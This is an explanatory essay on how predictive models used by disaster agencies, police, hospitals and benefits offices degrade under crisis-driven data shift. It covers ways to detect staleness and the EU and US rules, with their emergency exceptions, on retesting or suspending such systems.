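One Concern's accuracy claim is harder to defend, because the company had not disclosed how it tested accuracy. A high figure can mean little when the outcome is uncommon, as with Avon and Somerset's Offender model. After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, a map showing no damage would have been about 88 per cent accurate in one coastal area, based on Microsoft's count in ENTER.CO's *Microsoft revela qué zonas sufrieron más daños tras los terremotos en Venezuela*. One Concern may have used a stricter measure, but a buyer could not tell whether it had.

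In September 2020 outside reviewers gave One Concern a more favourable letter, which the company put on its website (One Concern, 2020). The reviewers had compared the model's estimates with recorded damage from the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California and the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, and with another simulation of a possible future earthquake. They found "generally good agreement" and attributed the systematic differences to building inventories, local ground motion, construction practices and other factors.

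This is better evidence than the company's slogan, but it is limited. The reviewers relied mainly on a meeting with One Concern's staff, gave no accuracy figures in the letter and did not state whether the company had also trained the model on those earthquakes. Agreement with another simulation could also mean that both are wrong in the same way. The reviewers urged the company to publish some of its work in scholarly journals. Carrier Management (2021) reported that the Japanese insurer Sompo invested another $45 million in the company in 2021.

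### Ten crews and 500 missing houses

The reviewers treated the inventory and the training data as separate things to improve, and a hypothetical example shows why emergency managers should do the same. A city divides ten rescue crews between two districts in proportion to predicted damage. District A has 600 buildings. District B has 900, but the inventory omits 500 of them, which are in a new estate. An earthquake damages one building in ten in both districts, which is the rate the model predicted.

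| What is wrong | Predicted damage (A, B) | Actual damage (A, B) | Crews sent (A, B) | Crews in proportion to actual damage (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory omits 500 buildings in B | 60, 40 | 60, 90 | 6, 4 | 4, 6 |
| Damage rate for B is out of date | 60, 90 | 60, 40 | 4, 6 | 6, 4 |

With the incomplete inventory, each crew in A has 10 damaged buildings to search and each crew in B has between 22 and 23. If the city had known about the estate, every crew would have had 15. Retraining the model would not help, because its damage rate is already right, so the city needs to add the estate to its inventory.

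In the bottom row, the inventory is complete, but the model was trained on earthquakes that struck before builders in B adopted stronger construction methods. It predicts 90 damaged buildings there, but only 40 are damaged. Recounting the buildings would not correct this error. The city needs damage records from similar newer buildings, or an engineer's estimate of how they hold up in an earthquake.

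A city can update its building inventory between disasters, using tax records, property listings and aerial pictures. According to the World Bank and GFDRR guide, researchers have also used machine learning on street-level photographs to identify buildings in Guatemala City that are vulnerable to earthquakes. An outdated damage relationship is harder to correct in advance because damage records come only from disasters. One Concern's reviewers suggested adding simulated damage from detailed engineering models, but warned that such data can carry the biases of the models that produced them.

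### Learning what damage looks like

Developers of image models also have few past disasters to train on. Many use xBD, a public collection of satellite pictures taken before and after 19 disasters between 2011 and 2019. Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues explain in *xBD* (2019) that annotators outlined the buildings in the earlier picture, laid the outlines over the later one and graded each building from 0 (no damage) to 3 (destroyed). Specialists from NASA, FEMA and the California Air National Guard checked random samples and found 2 to 3 per cent of the grades wrong.

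The collection is usually said to contain 850,736 buildings. The published counts for each damage grade, including unclassified buildings, add up to exactly half that, apparently because the larger figure includes each outline twice, once for each picture. About three-quarters of the graded buildings were undamaged.

The standard test on xBD is a poor measure of how well a model will work in a new emergency. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) shows that the test pictures come from disasters that are also in the training data. A model can therefore raise its score by recognising the roofs, soil and light it learned from training pictures of the same hurricane.

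Training on xBD's damage grades also encourages a model to use a building's surroundings as a shortcut. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that xBD defines flood damage partly by those surroundings. A house with water around it is graded as having minor damage, whatever the state of its walls. Surroundings are a weaker clue after an earthquake, when a collapsed building may stand beside an intact one.

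A stricter test excludes a whole disaster from training. *Quantum-Grassmann-Plucker Token Mixing for Deep Learning-Based Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) did this with the tornado that hit Tuscaloosa, Alabama, in April 2011. A standard model correctly recognised 84.5 per cent of undamaged buildings in disasters included in its training but only 56.7 per cent in Tuscaloosa, where it graded about a third of them as having minor damage. The best alternative design recognised 68.3 per cent there. Outdated training images are unlikely to be the cause, since Tuscaloosa is the earliest disaster in xBD. The model had not been trained on this tornado, and more recent images of other disasters might not have helped.

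### Two disasters that no team had seen

*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, a 2026 competition in which teams combined an ordinary satellite picture from before each disaster with a radar image from after it. Radar works at night and through cloud and smoke. The teams trained their models on 14 disasters, and the organisers tested the models on two from 2025 that were not in the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica.

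The main score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1. It depends on how closely a system outlines each building and whether it correctly labels the building as intact, damaged or destroyed. A loose outline can lower the score even when the label is right, so a score of 0.18 does not mean the system labelled only 18 per cent of buildings correctly.

| System | Familiar disasters | California and Jamaica |
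|---|---|---|
| Leader on familiar disasters | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.184 | 0.021 |
| Best on the new disasters | not reported | 0.182 |

Every team with a score in both rounds did worse on the new disasters. The teams' ranking also changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.35 between the two rounds, so an agency that bought the system with the best score on familiar disasters would have made a bad choice.

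Some of the fall came from the competition's rules, which let teams submit up to 20 times a day in the earlier round and so tune their systems to that particular test. But new disasters were hard even without that tuning. When the second-place team ran its own check by leaving a whole disaster out of training, its score fell from 0.267 to 0.148.

Chen and colleagues give several reasons. The images came from different sensors and showed different landscapes, and the pixel values in both kinds of image differed from those in the training data. Building density varied as well, with about 70 buildings per image tile in California and 19 in Jamaica. Local construction also matters, because the same force leaves different traces on different kinds of building. The type of damage differed too, as the fire destroyed 65 per cent of the buildings in the test area, while the hurricane left 55 per cent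 damaged but standing.

*Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) distinguishes a change in the share of damaged buildings from a change in how damage looks. The first is a base-rate shift. The winning team partly allowed for it with a system that identified the type of disaster, then lowered the threshold for "destroyed" if it was a wildfire.

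When appearances change, a model needs new examples. The winners had no labels for California or Jamaica, so they took their model's most confident predictions there, removed those that did not fit the type of disaster, and added the rest to the training data. This and a better method for merging overlapping outlines raised the score from 0.110 to 0.182. However, a model retrained on its own confident mistakes may repeat them.

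### Venezuela, June 2026

Relief agencies can avoid much of this problem by labelling pictures of the new disaster themselves. In Microsoft's HASTE system, a person marks examples of damage in the pictures, trains a model for that event alone and reviews its estimates, according to Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026). After the earthquakes in Venezuela, Catholic Relief Services and its partner Caritas Venezuela used HASTE's analysis to decide which areas to help first, and the UN's humanitarian office passed it on to other organisations. Microsoft also reported that HASTE maps informed decisions within an hour of an earthquake in Colombia that August.

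Microsoft assessed 72,162 buildings across about 210 square kilometres of Venezuela and classed 8,410 as damaged. Cloud hid just over 3,000 more, about 4 per cent of the total. If the earthquakes damaged these at the same rate as the visible ones, the map missed roughly 370 damaged buildings. Crews could skip hidden buildings if the map leaves them blank, so responders need to see which areas are unknown and which are intact.

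Pandey (2026) reports in *Satellite Data* that NASA's preliminary estimate was far higher, at over 58,000 buildings damaged or destroyed. The two figures are compatible because NASA's covered the whole country. Microsoft checked its predictions against reports from residents, which can reveal missed damage but are less useful for finding false alarms, since people have little reason to report an intact house. Microsoft's technical documentation describes HASTE's results as preliminary and calls for human checks.

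Labelling new pictures keeps what a model has learned about damage current, but the map of buildings used with it can still be out of date. Microsoft matched the damage in its pictures to pre-earthquake maps of buildings. If such a map omits a recently built hillside settlement, the count of damaged buildings may omit it too, even when the collapsed roofs are visible in the picture. Someone would have to add the missing homes to the map, which is quicker to do before an earthquake.

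## How an agency can tell that a model has gone stale

After an earthquake, rescuers learn within days whether a damage prediction was right. A police force or benefits office may wait months or years for the outcomes it needs to judge a forecast, so its earliest warning comes from the model's input data. Checking those data is quick and inexpensive, but it cannot show whether the predictions have become worse. In a crisis, an agency may have to decide whether to switch off a model before the outcomes are known.

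### Checking the inputs

The simplest check is whether every input still arrives. A daily count of blank fields would reveal a lost data source, such as the school records that Bristol's models lost, almost at once. The next check is whether the mix of cases has changed. Banks use the population stability index (PSI) for this, because they want to know whether a credit model still suits their applicants before any new loans go bad. An analyst sorts cases into groups by one feature, then compares each group's share of the training data with its share now:

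$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (\text{new}_i - \text{old}_i)\,\ln\frac{\text{new}_i}{\text{old}_i}$$

In an invented example, a benefits agency groups its claims by how many came from the same address.

| Claims from the address | Share of training data | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 60% | 0.058 |
| Two | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| Three or more | 5% | 20% | 0.208 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.280 |

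*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) repeats a rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable and one above 0.25 means it has shifted. By that rule, this agency's claims have shifted, mostly because crowded addresses are now four times as common.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that such cut-offs are hard to justify statistically. In a small office, the index rises by chance. If staff sort 100 new claims into ten groups that used to be equal in size, the PSI averages about 0.09 even when nothing has changed, and it passes 0.1 more than a third of the time. Ordinary significance tests, by contrast, flag differences too small to matter when there are 100,000 claims.

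A high PSI can also be a false alarm when the shift is real. If a factory closes and all its workers claim at once, the mix of claims changes, but the model may still be right about each of them. Changes in how data are recorded can also raise the PSI. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give an example in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, an appendix to a letter in a medical journal. When American insurance records switched to new diagnosis codes, one in six diagnostic categories became more or less common by over 20 per cent overnight, although the patients were the same. A high PSI in such a case would not mean that the patients had changed, but the model might still make errors because of the new codes.

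Concept shift is more dangerous because the index can miss it completely. Suppose claims from crowded addresses stay at 5 per cent of all claims. Before the crisis, half of them were fraudulent. Now only a tenth are, because most come from families who have moved in together. The PSI is zero, but the model still treats honest families as probable fraudsters. The average predicted risk is not a reliable check either, because shifts in two features can push it in opposite directions and cancel out, as du Pisanie and colleagues warn.

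### Getting outcomes sooner

An agency can detect that kind of error only from outcomes, which arrive late, a problem called label delay. A bank that counts defaults over 12 months cannot fully check this month's loans until next year. Durham's forecasts took two years to check, and PATTERN's took three.

An agency can shorten the wait by investigating a small random sample of cases straight away. In the ordinary year of the earlier fraud example, investigating 400 randomly chosen flagged claims would measure the model's precision to within about five percentage points. Recall is harder to measure because the frauds a model misses are scattered among many honest claims. A random sample of 400 unflagged claims would contain only about nine frauds, so recall could be anywhere between roughly 71 and 92 per cent. The audit also puts some honest people through an investigation purely by chance.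 It works only if investigators settle each case on evidence and the results come from live predictions, unlike those in Avon and Somerset's burglary log, which apparently came from repeatedly scoring an old file.

An agency can also get a partial answer from early outcomes. Durham could have counted serious offences within three months of each arrest and compared them with the three-month count for earlier suspects. But outcomes that arrive early may not be typical. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI systems that look up documents, proves that one monitor's guarantee still holds when outcomes arrive late, provided the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Fraud investigations are unlikely to meet that condition. An honest claimant with a passport may be cleared in a day, while a case against an organised ring may take a year, so early results would understate fraud.

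Developers can also run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, so that the predictions cannot change the outcomes they forecast. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, did this at the University of Michigan's hospital with a model that predicts *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that patients can catch there. They had trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017. Between July 2020 and June 2021 it scored 26,864 hospital stays and reached an AUC of 0.767, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's records, a difference that could easily be chance. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, worsened more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189.

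Ötles and colleagues traced most of the decline to the way the hospital's computers supplied the data, not to the pandemic or the old training data. Their earlier tests had used records from a research database, which the hospital had more time to complete and tidy, whereas the live model had to use whatever staff had entered so far. Retraining the model on newer records from the same research database would not have fixed that.

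Testing a model before launch can also keep an organisation from having to withdraw it later. American Express delayed its new fraud model by nearly a year after finding that pandemic shopping would make it raise far too many alerts, according to New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022).

### Prediction ranges that widen after mistakes

An agency can also publish a range with each forecast to show how uncertain it is. Suppose an ambulance service forecasts 200 calls for tomorrow, and 90 per cent of its past forecasts were wrong by 30 calls or fewer. The service can publish a range of 170 to 230. Conformal prediction uses this idea to produce ranges that contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time, even if the model is poor. The guarantee holds only if tomorrow resembles the days on which the service measured its errors.

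Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped that condition by correcting the range after every forecast:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the share of misses the agency will accept, say 0.1, and αₜ is the working value that sets the range for forecast t. The error term is 1 if the true number fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how much each result changes the working value. With γ at 0.005, as in Gibbs and Candès, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the range slightly. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, so the working value holds steady only when about one forecast in ten misses.

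In daily forecasts of share-price volatility, fixed ranges failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to their 90 per cent target. Gibbs and Candès also proved that the long-run miss rate approaches 10 per cent whatever happens to the data, but this guarantee doesn't help an emergency manager in the first weeks of a crisis. With these settings, the miss rate over T forecasts can differ from 10 per cent by up to 181/T, so guaranteeing it to within one percentage point would take 18,100 daily forecasts, or nearly 50 years. The method usually does much better than this worst case. Still, if calls jump so much that the forecast errors exceed every error in a fixed set of past ones, the range can miss 23 days in a row before it becomes unlimited. A larger step would make the range widen faster, but it would also make it fluctuate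 more in normal times.

The rule also needs each outcome before the next forecast. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies a version that applies each correction when the outcome arrives. With a delay of five days, the method adjusts the forecast for day 6 using only the outcome from day 1, and the forecast for day 11 using only the outcome from day 6. The method in effect splits into five sequences, each updated once every five days. With a 30-day delay, 23 misses in one sequence would take almost two years.

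El Halabi and Brandt suggest comparing the delay with how long past errors stay informative. A ten-day delay does little harm if forecasting errors follow the same pattern for months, but a lot if the pattern fades in three days. In their simulations, the ratio of the two explained performance well for one kind of data and less well for two others. A sudden shock has no stable time scale to compare the delay with. Adaptive ranges could help an ambulance service that counts its calls every night, but they could not have helped Durham correct two-year forecasts during a lockdown.

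### Eight prediction tasks during COVID-19

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested how reliable ordinary conformal prediction was during the pandemic. The eight tasks used supply-chain records and included predicting an order's payment terms and the sales office that would handle it. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, measured their errors on records from February to July, and tested them on later ones. Each prediction was a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90 per cent of the time. The results below are averages over 50 models per task.

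| Task | Possible answers | Sets with the right answer, February to July 2020 | Sets with the right answer, after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The other four tasks lost between 8.5 and 18.5 percentage points. When Lee repeated the exercise using only 2018 and 2019 data, no task lost more than two points, so ordinary ageing is unlikely to explain the declines.

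The PSI and two other drift tests flagged all eight tasks, including the sales office task, where performance barely fell. Lee's threshold for the PSI was only 0.002, so its flagging every task means little. Better evidence that drift is a poor guide to damage is that the two were almost unrelated in size, with a correlation of at most 0.19, though eight tasks are few for estimating a correlation. The models' own confidence was misleading as a warning, because it rose on the three tasks where performance collapsed.

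Heavy reliance on a single feature was a better warning sign. Its correlation with the loss was 0.83, and an agency can measure this reliance before launch. But Lee derived the warning level from these same eight tasks, and it flagged only one of two failures in other data. The relationship was also weak for random forests, the type of model Durham used.

Adaptive conformal inference restored much of the lost coverage, but for the sales group task it did so by listing 74 to 89 per cent of the 459 possible answers. A clerk cannot act on a list of 340 names, but its length does show that the model can no longer narrow down the answer.

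The evidence for retraining every three months is weak. Retraining raised coverage for shipping conditions by 18.9 points, but Lee ran this test only once, and the p-value was 0.11 after correction for testing three tasks, above the usual limit of 0.05. Even a gain of that size would leave coverage far below 90 per cent. The gain for payment terms was not statistically significant, and coverage for the sales group task rose from zero to 2.2 per cent.

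### Whether the decision still fits

An agency that finds drift still has to decide whether to change anything. Suppose a city has two police zones, drawn to share the work equally. If calls double everywhere, a drift test flags the change, but the old boundary still splits the work in half. If the calls move to one corner of the city, the agency needs to redraw the boundary.

Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, developed a test called RADAR that measures this directly. It estimates how much worse the current plan is than the best available one:

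$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of current plan}] - \min_{z}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of plan } z]$$

How good a plan is depends on what the planners wanted, such as how much they valued fast responses over equal workloads, and they seldom wrote that down. RADAR therefore infers a trade-off that would have made the original plan the best choice at the time. It then uses half of the recent data to find the best plan for today under the same trade-off, and the other half to compare the two plans. If it used the same data for both steps, the new plan could look better only because it had been fitted to that data. RADAR raises an alarm if the new plan outperforms the original by more than a tolerance that the agency chooses.

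In a simulated problem about dividing shelf space between products, RADAR raised far fewer false alarms than a standard test for any change in the data. When the shift was large but harmless, the standard test raised a false alarm in all 50 runs and RADAR in 6 per cent. When the shift was large and harmful, RADAR raised the alarm in 68 per cent of runs and the standard test in 66 per cent, so both missed about a third.

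Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to Atlanta, where a plan that took effect in December 2011 grouped 78 police beats into six zones. They used weekly response times and workloads, and allowed the plan to be up to 20 per cent worse than the best alternative. An ordinary drift test was above its alarm threshold at every check, so the police could not have used it to decide when to act. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016. The police kept the plan until March 2019, then replaced it because of uneven workloads and response times. The new zones reduced the imbalance in workload by 43 per cent and response times to urgent calls by 5.8 per cent.

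The Atlanta result is encouraging, but the researchers obtained it from old records, after the city had already changed its zones. RADAR's results also depend on the researchers having described the planners' aims correctly. If Atlanta had also wanted to keep certain neighbourhoods together, a plan that looked inadequate might have been a reasonable compromise. Atlanta's problem grew over years, whereas an emergency may provide only a few weeks of data. The test does have the advantage of a short label delay, because workloads and response times are known almost immediately. An agency can also account for disruption by setting a high tolerance when new zones would mean moving officers and commanders.

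### The sepsis alert at Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used another model, supplied by the health-record software company Epic, to warn staff of patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many.

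*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to a concept shift. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many patients had a fever because of the virus. One of the letter's writers chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off, and so knew the case well but also had a decision to defend.

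Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and compared the three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

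Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the same 953 alerts would have covered 14 per cent of those left. The other 410 alerts a day were new. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so these could have been false alarms or correct warnings about very ill people. The nurses were right that alerts had increased, but nobody has shown that the model had become less accurate.

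Pausing the model was still sensible. Even correct alerts take nurses' time, and many hospitals' sepsis procedures are designed for bacterial infections, so they may not suit a patient with COVID-19. The hospital also had little to lose. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model's AUC was 0.63 on patients from before the pandemic, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Only 12 per cent of patients with an alert went on to have sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight people to find one case.

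Staff can notice when a model sends too many alerts, but they rarely notice missing ones. New America describes a model that identified cancer patients who were likely to die soon, so that doctors could discuss their wishes with them. During the pandemic it became 30 per cent less likely to identify such a patient correctly. Sick people were avoiding hospitals, so their records contained less information. Staff would not have reported the missed patients, so an agency that relies on staff reports also needs random checks of the people its model does not flag.

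### Retraining, simpler rules, human review or suspension

If only the base rate has changed, an agency can use the random audit to estimate the new rate and correct the old model's probabilities without retraining. For other shifts, *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of a new model against the cost of worse predictions. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a week, each mistake costs $100, and building and checking a new model costs $50,000. If the new model reduces the error rate by one percentage point, it prevents 100 mistakes a week, which saves $10,000 a week and covers the model's cost in five weeks.

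*When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making decisions until the new one is ready. If preparation takes six weeks, the crisis has to last 11 weeks before the agency breaks even on retraining. If shops reopen in week eight, the agency has paid for a model that is already going stale. Crisis records can also be worse training data than older records. Child-protection reports, for example, dropped when schools closed. An agency that retrains should therefore keep the earlier version and compare both on each new random sample.

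Retraining is most promising where outcomes arrive quickly. During the pandemic, Greek border authorities used a system that chose which travellers to test for the virus and learned from the results. New America reports that it was four times as accurate as random testing at finding infected people without symptoms. Togo obtained fresh labels almost as quickly with its emergency phone survey, but a fraud office cannot rely on a survey for labels because dishonest claimants are unlikely to admit to fraud.

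A simpler rule is quick to introduce and easy to explain, but it treats different people alike. In Togo's rural programme, paying everyone in the poorest prefectures would have missed more of the poor than the phone model did. A simple rule can also rest on stale assumptions. A rule that stops every claim from a crowded address would wrongly stop claims from families who have moved in together, just as a model would.

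Human reviewers can consider facts that the model never received, but they need time. In the fraud example, reviewing the ordinary year's 12,500 flagged claims at half an hour each would take 6,250 hours. A surge of claims can overwhelm reviewers, as it did California's staff in 2020. Reviewers' instincts also come from the years before the crisis, and Durham's custody officers were no more accurate than HART. Review makes the most sense where a mistake would do the most harm, such as by stopping a family's only income.

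Suspending a model does less harm when there is less fraud for it to catch. In an ordinary year, switching off the fraud flags without replacing them would let 8,000 fraudulent claims through and spare 4,500 honest claimants from being flagged. When fraud falls to 1 per cent of claims, it would let 800 through and spare 4,950. An agency can also stop acting on the scores but keep recording them. Recording them costs little, and once outcomes are known, the agency can compare them with the scores to help decide whether to switch the model back on.

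## Legal duties and their emergency exceptions

Until recently, most agencies decided for themselves whether to retest a model or switch it off. The European Union, the United States and Canada now have rules that limit this choice. But the EU has postponed its main requirements until December 2027, and both the EU and the US government sometimes let agencies skip checks.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

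Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. These include models that help police judge how likely a person is to offend, help authorities decide who gets benefits, or grade students. Software that ranks only places, as PredPol did, is not on the Act's high-risk list.

The EU AI Act requires developers to train and test high-risk systems on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting in which an agency will use the system. In effect, these rules bar developers from launching a system with stale training data, although the Act sets no maximum age for records. Developers must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and maintain it while the system is in use. Standards bodies are still working out how developers can meet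 these requirements, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires agencies to monitor the systems they use and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If agencies have reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the developer and the national regulator. An introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that public authorities must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and update the assessment when the facts behind it change.

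A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone uses it. The developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A lockdown does not trigger a new assessment, because the software stays the same even though the conditions around it change. An agency must therefore rely on its own monitoring to notice that its model has gone stale in a crisis, which is slow when outcomes take years to observe.

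Giving a high-risk system a new purpose counts as modifying it, so an agency that does this takes on the developer's duties, including the duty to assess the system again. Under such a rule, the US Department of Justice would probably have had to reassess PATTERN before using it to choose prisoners for home confinement, unless it relied on an emergency exception.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

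Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses described above, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review lists law enforcement and education among the uses affected.

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting individual crime solely from profiling | 2 February 2025 |
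| Regulators' enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 |
| Emergency exception in Article 46 | 2 August 2026, with little effect until December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for new police, benefits and education systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for public authorities' existing systems | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The ban already forbids police from using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to help a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The word "solely" leaves room for dispute. A force with a tool like HART could argue that its officers also made their own judgement, but Durham's officers often disagreed with the tool, so a court might ask whether the officer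 or the tool decided how a suspect was treated. The ban applies regardless of a model's accuracy, so a newly trained model that relies only on profiling is as illegal as a stale one.

The 2030 date gives agencies an incentive to leave old models unchanged. From December 2027, a significantly redesigned model will have to meet the high-risk duties immediately, while agencies will have almost three more years before an unchanged one must comply. Whether retraining the same design on newer records counts as a significant change is debatable.

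The EU's older data protection law fills part of the gap by restricting fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and a separate directive does the same for police. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a welfare office that stops a payment because of a fraud score.

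### Using a system before its assessment

Article 46 of the AI Act lets an agency use a high-risk system before the conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life, health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The European Commission's *Recital 130* justifies the exception on the grounds that rapid access to new technology may be crucial for people's health and safety.

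Normally the national regulator must agree first, and its permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. Police and civil-protection bodies can move faster in an urgent situation if there are exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety:

1. The agency starts using the system without permission.
2. It asks the regulator for authorisation during the use or afterwards, without undue delay.
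3. The regulator may agree only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.
4. If the regulator refuses, the agency must stop using the system immediately and discard all its results.
5. If the regulator agrees, it informs the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission can require it to withdraw an unjustified authorisation.

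The emergency exception allows a system to be used before it has passed the ordinary assessment, but the system must still meet the same standards. For most police and benefits systems, the developer carries out the ordinary assessment without any outside body. An emergency authorisation needs a regulator's approval, so on paper these systems get more outside scrutiny in an emergency than in normal times.

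In practice the regulator may have little evidence on which to base its decision. If a police force starts using a risk score in the first week of a lockdown, the only test results will come from before the lockdown. Refusal also comes too late for people who have already been searched or arrested, even if police delete the list of suspects. Deletion could even remove records that a wrongly targeted person needs for a complaint, so a regulator would do well to keep a sealed copy.

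Outsiders may never learn that police used the exception, because regulators need not share sensitive operational data with the Commission or other countries. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties, argues in *Cop out security exemptions in the Artificial Intelligence Act* that the development of security AI is already largely hidden from the public.

Article 46 took effect in August 2026 because the July amendment did not postpone that part of the Act. But the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. A police force that rushes a new risk score into use in early 2027 will not need the Article 46 exception, because the assessment will not yet be compulsory.

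### The American minimum practices

US federal agencies already have comparable duties under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used to forecast crime, score individuals' risk or detect benefit fraud is high-impact. The memo does not bind states or cities, so it would not have covered the Los Angeles police or California's unemployment office.

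Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt seven practices:

- test the system before use, in a way that reflects expected real-world results;
- assess its impact, including the quality of its data, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it;
- monitor it for harm and for changes in its data or context;
- train the staff who use it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
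- give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback.

The monitoring duty requires agencies to look for "changes to the context of use or associated data", which is close to an explicit mention of stale data. If a system does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it. The 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced also required agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a finding of fraud. M-25-21 does not list this duty, though other laws may still require notice.

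Waivers are the closest thing to an emergency exception. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, confirm every year that it is still valid and reassess it if conditions change significantly. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons, as far as law and policy allow. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies must still follow them where practicable.

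Agencies have rarely used waivers. After the April deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one waiver at the Department of Energy, for a document-search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. Agencies can also avoid the practices by reclassifying a system. The Department of Energy moved two systems out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency moved one. Some of these changes may have been correct, since a records-management tool may have little effect on anyone's rights.

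The definition leaves agencies considerable room to argue that a system is not high-impact. In August 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). By the same reasoning, an agency might argue that a fraud score only supports an investigator. But if investigators almost always follow the score, it is hard to deny that the score is a principal basis for their decisions.

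Agencies can keep poor records even for systems they accept are high-impact. The tax service's inspector general examined five such systems that help choose which cases to work on. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality tests. Staff told the inspector general that they had checked the data. They may well have, but without records nobody can compare the data from before and after a crisis.

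### A broader waiver at Homeland Security

M-25-21 was still in force in autumn 2026, but a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive that took effect in September had given the department's chief AI officer a broader waiver power. The officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that the power comes with no independent review, public notice or expiry date.

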